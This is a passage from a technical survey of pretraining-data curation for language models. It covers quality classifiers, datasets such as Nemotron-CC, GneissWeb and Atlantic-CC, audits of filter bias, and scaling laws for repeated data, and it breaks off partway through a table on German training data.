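FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both discard around 90% of the text that a quality classifier scores. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through DCLM-Baseline about four times. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to discard less. They combined several classifiers where DCLM used one, applied fewer hand-written rules, and had a language model rephrase part of the text. The resulting dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 4.4 trillion original and 1.9 trillion synthetic.

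Su and colleagues describe two ways to use this collection. A developer can train on all of it, which is about as good as DCLM and contains four times as much distinct original text. DCLM has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1.1 trillion of them are unique. Alternatively, a developer can train on the best part of the collection, which is smaller but better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU with this part than with DCLM.

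In NVIDIA's runs at this budget, Nemotron-CC's high-quality part averaged 60.1 on ten tests, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, according to *Physics of Language Models*. Filtering may not explain all of Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM, since the high-quality part includes rephrased text, which the same paper gives as a likely reason for the dataset's quality.

For *GneissWeb*, Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM (2026) tried many combinations of filters on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They decided from the start to consider only combinations that kept at least 10 trillion. Their recipe first removes any passage of more than 50 tokens that has already appeared in the same portion of the data. It then scores each page in several ways. Two fastText classifiers measure how closely the page resembles good text. A readability formula adds the number of words to the number of very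 short words and divides by the number of sentences. Another filter detects pages that break into tokens in an abnormal way.

The readability limit depends on the subject. Pages about science, education, technology and health tend to be harder to read, so a single limit would have thrown out good medical writing along with run-on spam.

Gohari and colleagues at IBM trained models of 1.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 350 billion tokens for the comparisons at the smallest and largest sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, GneissWeb beat FineWeb by an average of 2.73 points on 11 tests and 1.75 points on a wider set of 20. If every test counts equally, the gain on the nine added tests was only about half a point. The team chose its recipe by its effect on test scores, so a smaller gain on a wider set is expected, and the 20-test average is the better estimate of what a developer would get. That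 gain is still fair for a filter that keeps two thirds of its input. The team claims superiority only over other datasets of at least 5 trillion tokens, which excludes DCLM and FineWeb-Edu.

### Filtering in other languages

Nearly all of this work concerns English. Messmer and colleagues applied the same approach to Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish, starting from FineWeb-2, a multilingual crawl cleaned mostly by rules. Their reference set mixed exam questions with examples of instructions and answers. Their best filter uses a small multilingual model to convert each page's first 512 tokens into 768 numbers, which a tiny neural network then scores. They kept the top 10% of pages in Chinese, German and French, 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, so that each language still had about 70 billion tokens.

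A 1-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens, but the baseline was weak. After 119 billion tokens of unfiltered French, it scored 27.1% on the French version of MMLU, two points above guessing, and the filtered data raised that to 29.0%. MMLU questions were also part of the filter's reference set, so although the model never trained on them directly, the filter selected pages that resembled them. The improvement on other tests is more reassuring, and it was clearest in the three languages where strict filtering was feasible.

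Filtering could also make models worse, depending on the reference set. Used alone, two of the five sources of good examples produced models that ranked below the unfiltered baseline. One was a collection of regional exam questions whose German portion came mostly from driving tests.

Filtering also changed the effect of training one model on several languages. Such a model usually does worse in each language than a model trained only on that language, even when both see the same amount of text in it. Messmer's team trained a five-language model on 595 billion tokens, 119 billion per language. Its French was slightly worse than a French-only model's with unfiltered text, but slightly better with filtered text. The same happened in every other language except Chinese.

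*Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026) reports a larger effort by DatologyAI. The company's models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on a trillion tokens and reached competitive multilingual scores with 4 to 10 times less compute than strong public models. This is weaker evidence than a fixed-recipe experiment would provide, because the public models also differ in architecture and training, and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells data curation.

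### Generative Curation

Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, uses a single language model in place of both the extraction software and the quality filters. The model receives the raw code of a web page and a plain-language description of useful training text. It then either turns the page into clean training text or rejects it.

In the experiment, each method started with the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Generative Curation produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. At 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, and on two suites of tests, models trained on its text had lower (better) bits per byte than models trained on either of the other datasets, by as much as 12.9%.

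This weakens the earlier datasets' assumption that a developer must trade quantity for quality. DCLM's low yield seems to have come largely from its crude tools. A classifier that can only accept or reject whole pages must either discard a good article surrounded by menus and advertisements or keep all of it. A language model can extract just the article. But Liang's overall result doesn't separate the effect of better extraction from that of better quality assessment, and a language model that writes out the clean text may also improve the wording.

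Running a large model over billions of pages would be very expensive, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a 26-million-parameter transformer (the standard architecture of language models), and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT, a model designed to analyze text rather than generate it. The cascade matches the large model's decision to keep or discard a page 94.6% of the time.

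That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter can easily agree with the large model when most pages are bad. DCLM keeps about 1.6% of its text, and 13.5 times that is roughly a fifth. If the large model kept that share, a filter that discarded everything would agree with it about 80% of the time.

The training results are more persuasive. Surprisingly, the cascade did better than the curator it imitates, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% on the two larger model sizes. The extra gain may have come from the quantity of text, because a curator that uses less compute can process far more of the archive, giving the model more fresh text to learn from.

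Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. It is 4.5 times the size of DCLM-Baseline and large enough for a training run like Llama 3's without repeating any data. But the models in these comparisons had at most 2.9 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the advantage lasts in a model that would need that much text.

### Curated text that comes from the web

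In all these experiments, the best-performing dataset was selected from the web. DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, GneissWeb and Atlantic-CC come from Common Crawl, as does the original text in Nemotron-CC. Curated and web-scale data therefore overlap, and the main question for most developers is how to select from a crawl and how strictly.

OpenWebText, the oldest of the well-known datasets, dates from 2019 and holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The votes were a form of human curation that covered a very small part of the web.

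Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the web archive already contains decades of deliberate curation by Wikipedia's editors, people who answer and rank questions on Stack Exchange, and scientists who post their papers. Hall also notes that the largest companies appear to have moved to their own crawlers.

A crawler can select pages before downloading them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, Craw4LLM, that predicts which links lead to text useful for pretraining and follows those first. It visited 21% of the pages, and the data it collected gave over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection from all of them.

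Developers can also use quality scores to decide how much weight to give text, instead of only whether to keep it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data behind the Marin models. The team gathered 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, removed duplicates and test questions, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. It then ran about 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from each group's share. Good text can appear many times in the resulting mix, and poor text can stay in at a low weight because, Held argues, much of what a model later encounters will also be messy. This approach uses fixed-budget experiments to build production training data, and the developer doesn't have to choose a quality cutoff in advance.

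### Six years of datasets at one budget

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used the same design to measure progress over time. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a public model recipe, then trained combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. This supports comparing datasets with a fixed recipe, since the rankings would mean little if they changed with every new architecture.

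The training budget was only 10¹⁹ FLOP, half the compute of DCLM's smallest size. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Patel and Han warn that the gain from better data may shrink in larger models, which have spare capacity for low-quality text. They add that a developer who filters harshly and then trains for a long time has to repeat the text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

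NVIDIA's comparison partly addresses the first worry, because it used nearly 5,000 times as much compute and models trained on the three datasets still scored up to 7 points apart. But all three datasets were carefully filtered, so the result doesn't show how a barely filtered crawl would have done at that size. Converting a gap in points into a reduction in compute would also take more runs. The factor of 12 is therefore best read as a figure for small models.

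### Dependence on a few tests

Most of these rankings are based on ten to twenty benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice and several shared between studies. Messmer's team compared four English datasets with a 1-billion-parameter model and 119 billion tokens, and the highest-scoring dataset varied from test to test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of the nine tests.

| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Messmer and colleagues' filter |
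|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 30.1 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.3 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.6 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 38.5 | 37.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest next event) | 59.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 |

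FineWeb-Edu scored highest on the school and exam questions, as one would expect from a filter that selects educational pages. But it scored below FineWeb, the dataset it was selected from, on four of the nine tests, and the least filtered dataset scored highest on everyday physical tasks. Average scores hide these differences, and they also depend on the training budget and the mix of tests. FineWeb-Edu would rank first in a suite with more exam questions, and more trivia would favour DCLM. The two datasets' averages were almost level in this comparison but nearly 4 points apart in NVIDIA's.

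Benchmark questions also leak onto the web, and a filter that looks for exam-like text may collect them. *Gaperon*, a 2026 paper by Godey and colleagues that Common Crawl highlights, found that neural quality filters amplify this contamination. Messmer's team checked their own English data by deleting every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test, which removed 0.19% of the filtered set and 0.16% of FineWeb. The filtered data's lead over FineWeb on MMLU fell from 3.7 points to 1.7, and its TriviaQA score fell from 8.2% to 3.8%, but it still ranked first on average. Some of the drop may be chance, since the same cleaning improved the average rank of the unfiltered French data, which it should not have helped. Either way, differences of a point or two between single runs are weak grounds for choosing a dataset.

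## Studies of what quality filters keep and discard

Fixed-budget experiments rank filters by test scores, but they do not show what kinds of page a filter keeps or why those pages help. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation and found it mostly wrong. According to that explanation, filtering helps because the classifier finds more text like the reference set, which developers would like to train on but have too little of.

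### What a quality classifier ranks by

Let p_ref(x) be the share of the reference set made up of documents like x, and p_web(x) their share of the web pool. A classifier that trains on equal numbers from each, and learns to distinguish them as well as possible, gives x the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

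The score rises with the ratio r, so the classifier ranks pages by r. A page can rank high because the reference set contains many similar pages or because the web contains very few.

Importance sampling, a rival method, is designed to imitate the reference set. It draws pages with probability proportional to r, so each type of page is as common in the selection as in the reference set. The two methods can produce very different selections, as an example with two types of page shows.

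| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference set | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of the web pool | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Ratio r | 20 | 1 |
| Classifier score | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Pages in a pool of one million | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Pages kept by a classifier with a cutoff at r = 5 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pages kept by importance sampling | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Type B is more common than type A in the reference set, but the classifier discards all of it because it is just as common on the web. With a cutoff below 1, the classifier would keep all 51,000 pages, and type B would outnumber type A by 50 to 1. No cutoff reproduces the reference set's ratio of 5 to 2.

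### Higher test scores, worse imitation

Nait Saada's team took its pages from RedPajama-V2, a pool of 32 trillion tokens, and trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each. The five reference sets were OpenOrca (instructions with machine-written answers), KnowledgePile (web pages rich in subject knowledge), OpenWebMath, DCLM's mix of two datasets (instructions and Reddit explanations), and questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. Even the strictest filter left enough text to train on without repeating any.

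Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter with four of the five reference sets. With the fifth, OpenWebMath, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

Loss on the reference set, by contrast, fell under light filtering and rose again under strict filtering for every reference set except ARC-Easy. Models trained on data from the strictest OpenOrca and KnowledgePile filters predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the whole pool did.

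For a model large enough to learn its training text perfectly, the loss on the reference set is

$$H(p_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{kept}})$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the reference text, which filtering does not change. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the kept text has the same distribution as the reference set and grows as the two distributions diverge. A rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering makes the training text less like the reference set, although a model of 350 million parameters gives only a rough measure of the difference.

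The ratio explains the U-shaped curve. The team sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score and measured the loss on each. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the top-scoring group but rose sharply on the bottom one. In the example, a model trained on strictly filtered data learns more about type A but nothing about type B, which makes up more of the reference set. The classifier in effect filters the reference set too, dropping the part that looks like ordinary web text.

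Continued training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score, but training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not. The rest of KnowledgePile may therefore be less useful for passing tests. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but also lower test accuracy. When ARC-Easy was both the reference set and the test, imitating it closely improved both loss and accuracy. Close imitation is worthwhile when the reference set is the actual target, but most reference sets are only a stand-in for the target.

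Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered web text can beat the reference set used to select it. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the new set, and a model trained on the top 1% of the pool by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%. Because the new reference set was itself loosely filtered web text, and earlier runs had already shown that stricter filtering helps, the result doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of hand-picked writing.

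### A test of whether the score measures quality

If a filter ranks text by real quality, its top-ranked text should be better to learn from in general. Nait Saada and colleagues check this with a test they call data-conditioning. Clean text passes if a model trained on it predicts dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the same amount of dirty text does.

If training were perfect, clean text could never produce a better model, for the same reason that selection cannot improve on a pool that matches the target. Any advantage must come from clean text being easier to learn from in a limited training run.

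In one study, researchers made artificially dirty datasets by scrambling the word order of a chosen share of documents. Models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted a dirtier mixture better than models trained on that dirtier mixture itself. The main exception was models trained with no scrambled documents, which had not learned to predict scrambled text. Scaling laws fitted to models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggest that the advantage of cleaner training data mostly holds at larger scales, though it narrows with longer training.

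Text ranked by an OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided the pool into bands by score, the middle bands were better to train on than the bottom 30%, and also better than the top 5%, even for predicting the top 5%. The classifier could identify bad text, but its ranking of the rest didn't track how useful the text was for training. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may have benefited from their greater variety.

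The scores depended partly on document length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier favoured short pages. Removing the shortest documents from the reference set did not eliminate this bias, which disappeared only when the team also chose shorter web pages as negative examples.

### Early evidence of over-filtering

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao, a researcher at the open research group EleutherAI, tested a filter like GPT-3's, with web pages popular on Reddit as the reference set. Gao varied the filter's strictness so that it discarded between 41% and 93% of Common Crawl documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the filtered text at each setting. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7% of documents,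 more than Gao did at any setting.

Gao attributed the fall to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. To check, Gao measured what share of the surviving documents resembled books or medical abstracts, two kinds of good writing that are rare among Reddit links. The share resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts dropped sooner. Accuracy on a test of medical research questions also fell suddenly, slightly after the abstracts began to disappear.

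Discarding 90% of a crawl can still improve a model, as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu show. A strict filter amplifies any bias in its reference set, so the harm depends on how well that set matches the tests used to evaluate the model.

### Selecting text to match the tests

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes BETR, a method that selects text directly for its similarity to benchmark questions. BETR converts the questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks the sampled pages by their similarity to each question and scores each page by its best rank for any question. BETR then trains a fastText classifier to identify the top-scoring tenth and applies the classifier to the full pool.

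The team used only the benchmarks' training questions where they existed, and removed overlaps with the test questions from one of its two pools. Neither precaution made much difference to the results, so leaked answers probably don't explain them.

Across more than 500 training runs, models trained on text matched to ten common benchmarks reached the same average score on those benchmarks as models trained on text chosen by DCLM's filter, with 1.8 to 2.5 times less compute, depending on the data pool. Matching text to a single benchmark produced models with much more uneven performance. The table gives scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens.

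| Text selected to match | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Changing only the selection target raised MMLU accuracy from just above chance to 53%. Unfiltered text gave an average score of 56.0 at this size, so selecting for HellaSwag lowered the average. Selecting text that resembled prestigious sources did not improve on unfiltered text either, with averages of 55.9 for Wikipedia and 52.6 for scientific papers.

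The best keep rate also seemed to depend on compute. Of the four rates that Mizrahi and colleagues tried, keeping the top 3% worked best below about 10²¹ FLOP and 10% worked best around 10²². They extrapolated that 30% should work best beyond 10²³, since their fitted runs stop at 6 × 10²¹. The best rate shifted much more slowly when a model of fixed size trained for longer. Nait Saada's team looked for the same trend and found none that was clear above the noise, but their largest listed run used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so they may have stopped before the best rate starts to change.

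A filter can improve test scores simply by choosing pages on the right subjects. To measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from this, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They then copied the proportions of topics and formats in each filter's output but ignored its scores for individual pages. The FineWeb-Edu proportions alone kept up to 84% of that filter's gain, so it works largely by selecting subjects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that it favours education, history and politics over business, entertainment and travel. The DCLM proportions kept considerably less of that filter's gain. Its classifier seems to detect something finer than topic or format, though Wettig's results don't identify it.

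Wettig and colleagues also found that extra science and academic writing improves results on MMLU, whereas tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion improve results on HellaSwag. A developer can balance the two by first setting the proportion of each category and then applying the quality filter within it. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on nine tests to 56.2, from 54.2 with the FineWeb-Edu filter alone. Blending differently filtered datasets also works. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a family of small models, a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better of the two on most of the tests where they differed.

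### Whose writing the filters remove

Topic preferences also affect whose writing gets into the training data. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the reference set. The study applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, whose postcodes could be linked to census data.

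Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Average scores were one percentage point higher where local home values were double, where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 points higher, or where the share of residents in urban areas was 14 points higher. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, other things being equal.

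The scores also had little to do with other ideas of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so a filter of this kind will improve the accuracy of the training text only by accident. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiner's was 0.12, and the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiner's score did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored high, presumably because they resemble published commentary, and essays on travelling in groups scored low. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

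Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the audit to 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. They tested ten filters, of which five compare pages with reference text, one applies the Gopher rules and four identify English. When the GPT-3-style filter removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. Pages by journalists and game developers were among those it scored highest. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, though again the effect was small.

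Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same topic, though they had expected the organisations' polished prose to score higher. They did not find a significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. They did find a regional bias in the English detectors, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in two languages, while others were in English but full of foreign names. Asian pages still scored lowest after the team allowed for differences in topic.

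These audits cover older filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined how newer ones affect African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than mainstream white English. An automatic classifier found it in about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, so the educational filter reduced its share roughly thirtyfold.

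The absolute numbers are unreliable because the classifier learned the dialect from Twitter. Human judges who were native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 texts it flagged. They also thought that about half of the genuine-looking examples in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by native speakers, and some came from corporate marketing accounts. Keeping more of this text would not necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. Deas and colleagues suggest that the sources of the text may matter more than the filters, since everyday conversation rarely appears online.

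None of the three audits trained a model on the text the filters removed. They show a skew in the data, but its effect on what models can do is still unmeasured.

### Whether every selection has a target

A developer might reply that this skew is unavoidable. Mizrahi and colleagues write that "every data selection method inherently has a target", even if developers reach it only by adjusting their filters until benchmark scores rise. Gururangan and colleagues accept much the same premise and conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose. On this view, not filtering also has a target, which is more web text.

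Good filters can favor different pages, which suggests that there is no universal scale of quality. Mizrahi's team compared DCLM's filter with two versions of their own, one matched to ten common benchmarks and one to 39 others. The three had only 19% of their top-ranked documents in common. Each benchmark-matched version did best on the kind of test it was matched to. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trained on data selected for the ten benchmarks led on those with 66.5, but on the other 39 it scored 44.2, behind DCLM's 46.3 and the other version's 46.4. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found no reference set that was best on every test.

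DCLM's filter also selects text that helps on some tests more than others. In the same long runs, the ten-test average was 63.3 for the pool without a quality classifier and 64.8 with DCLM's filter. Nearly all of the net gain came from MMLU and the two ARC science tests. On HellaSwag, PIQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (a test of factual questions), training on the filtered text gave slightly lower scores than training on the pool it came from.

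The choice of target still matters, though, and the reply goes too far if it implies otherwise. Training on text matched to the 39 benchmarks gave a score of 65.0 on the ten benchmarks that were never targeted, compared with 64.8 for DCLM's text. In shorter runs, matching up to five benchmarks improved results on untargeted tests only slightly, but adding more improved them steadily. A broad target therefore captures something that many tasks share, and part of that is probably the absence of bad text, which Nait Saada's classifier could also detect.

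The reply also doesn't address the audits' findings. A developer who wants a model to pass science exams has no reason to want fewer pages by home inspectors, and a preference for short documents serves no purpose. These are side effects of a crude classifier, and developers can measure and reduce them, as Wettig's team did for topics. Broader benchmarks would help only with abilities that somebody has written a test for. Deas and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks are unlikely to contain any African American Language, so a developer who tunes a filter to them has no incentive to keep text written in it.

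## Experiments on repeating a small good dataset against using more, worse text

A strict filter shrinks the training set, so a long enough training run will use up the text that passes it. The developer must then either repeat the good text or loosen the filter and accept text of lower average quality. This choice doesn't arise in most fixed-budget comparisons, because their runs are short enough to use fresh text throughout.

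### The supply of public text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

The estimate of 300 trillion "effective" tokens adjusts for both quality and repetition. In the underlying paper, first posted in 2022 and since revised, Villalobos and colleagues use the size of Google's index to estimate that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens. They assume that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that repetition multiplies its value by three to five. The 300 trillion figure therefore counts each good token several times. Without repetition,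 the same assumptions leave roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens.

The estimate also depends on what counts as good text. In 2022 the team estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that half of it had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. They raised the estimate fivefold after the RefinedWeb experiments showed that filtered web pages could work as well as these sources.

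For a single developer, the shortage starts much earlier. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so the run would take 5.3 passes, or epochs. Only about 1.1 trillion of those tokens are unique, so the model would see the average passage about 18 times. At Olmo 3's ratio of 170 tokens per parameter, the run would take 45 epochs. The problem will probably grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

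### The falling value of repeated text

The usual advice, that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, comes from Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They replaced the token count in the scaling law with an effective count. For U unique tokens and R epochs beyond the first, it is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

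The fitted constant R* determines how fast repeats lose their value, and the effective count cannot exceed U(1 + R*). Villalobos and colleagues take the 2023 results to imply a maximum of 3 to 15 times U. If the maximum is 15 times U, four epochs on the same text are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, ten are worth 7.6, and forty 14.1.

In this formula, extra epochs can stop helping but can never make the model worse. But real models eventually overfit, meaning they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most overfitted runs out of their fit, as Kim and colleagues point out.

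Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add the harm as a separate term. Their simplest formula counts repeated tokens as fresh and then charges a penalty:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{b}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The penalty rises with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model memorises a small dataset more easily. To test a more flexible version of the formula, the team trained the model that each formula predicted would be best for 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The original scaling law led to a 280-million-parameter model trained for 12 epochs, which reached a perplexity of 25.3. Muennighoff's formula led to 500 million parameters, 7 epochs and a perplexity of 23.9. The new formula led to 700 million parameters and 5 epochs, and gave the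 best perplexity, 22.9.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's 2023 study took from Hoffmann's runs. These constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs. Constants refitted to those single-epoch runs explained 99%, and the two analyses agreed when the refitted constants were used.

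### Unfiltered images that overtook filtered ones

If good data loses value with repetition, a filter that is best for a short training run may be too strict for a long one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The researchers started with 128 million captioned images and used a filter copied from the LAION dataset to keep the 10% whose captions fitted best.

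After 128 million samples, models trained on the filtered images scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks than models trained on the unfiltered pool. The lead then shrank, and after about 450 million samples the models trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher. By then, training had used each filtered image more than 30 times and each unfiltered image fewer than four times.

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a half-life. They describe a model's error after n samples as anᵇ + d, where b is negative and is further below zero for more useful data. Each repetition moves b closer to zero:

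$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

After τ repetitions, b halves. The team estimated b and τ separately for each band of quality, then used them to predict the results of mixing bands without training on the mixtures. The best filter depended on compute. When they ranked images by how well the captions matched, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best for a run of 32 million samples, but looser filters did better for 640 million.

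The crossing point of 450 million samples probably doesn't apply to text. CLIP learns by comparing images with one another's captions, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that with a pool ten times as large, the reversal might come much later than 40 epochs. Developers also routinely train CLIP for 30 to 40 epochs, but rarely train language models for more than three or four. The experiment compared a filter with no filter, while text developers usually choose between a strict filter and a looser one.

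### Ten epochs of DCLM against one epoch of its superset

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, ran a comparison closer to that choice. They used DCLM-Baseline, the top-scoring tenth of a larger dataset that had been filtered only by RefinedWeb's rules. Both datasets need the same amount of crawled text, and ten epochs of the smaller one take as many tokens as one epoch of the larger one. Across several compute budgets, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave better test scores than one epoch of the larger dataset, provided that the team raised the weight decay.

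Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training keeps moving it away from zero. This makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, a term for techniques that limit overfitting. The table gives CORE scores for a model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained each time for 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

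| Epochs | Unique tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Replacing 90% of the text with repeats lowered the score by 6.1 points at the usual weight decay, but by only 2.7 when each condition used its best weight decay. The team suggests multiplying weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of epochs. At ten epochs, that would slightly more than triple it, but doubling worked better.

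This result comes from a run short enough that the superset did not have to be repeated. A run ten times as long would require either 100 epochs of DCLM-Baseline or ten of the superset. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, repeating the small set many times will do worse than training for a couple of epochs on the large one.

They also question whether every document should repeat equally often. DCLM-Baseline contains many near-duplicates (83% of the version built from the larger of two crawls they compared), and pages with many copies tend to be better. In one test, they kept one copy of each document that appeared at least seven times. This discarded more than 96% of the documents, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rest scored 45.8 on CORE, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the whole dataset. Removing all duplicates before sampling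 gave only 41.7, because good pages no longer appeared more often than others. When unique text was scarce, the best plan allowed up to five copies of the top documents and fewer of the rest, but it scored only 0.8 points higher than a simple cutoff.

### A smaller web

For languages other than English, developers face this choice at much smaller training budgets. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, trained German models with 350 million parameters for 100 billion tokens each. Their strictest selection required documents to be coherent, informative and educational, and kept about 5% of them.

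| German training text | Unique tokens | Epochs | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.35 |
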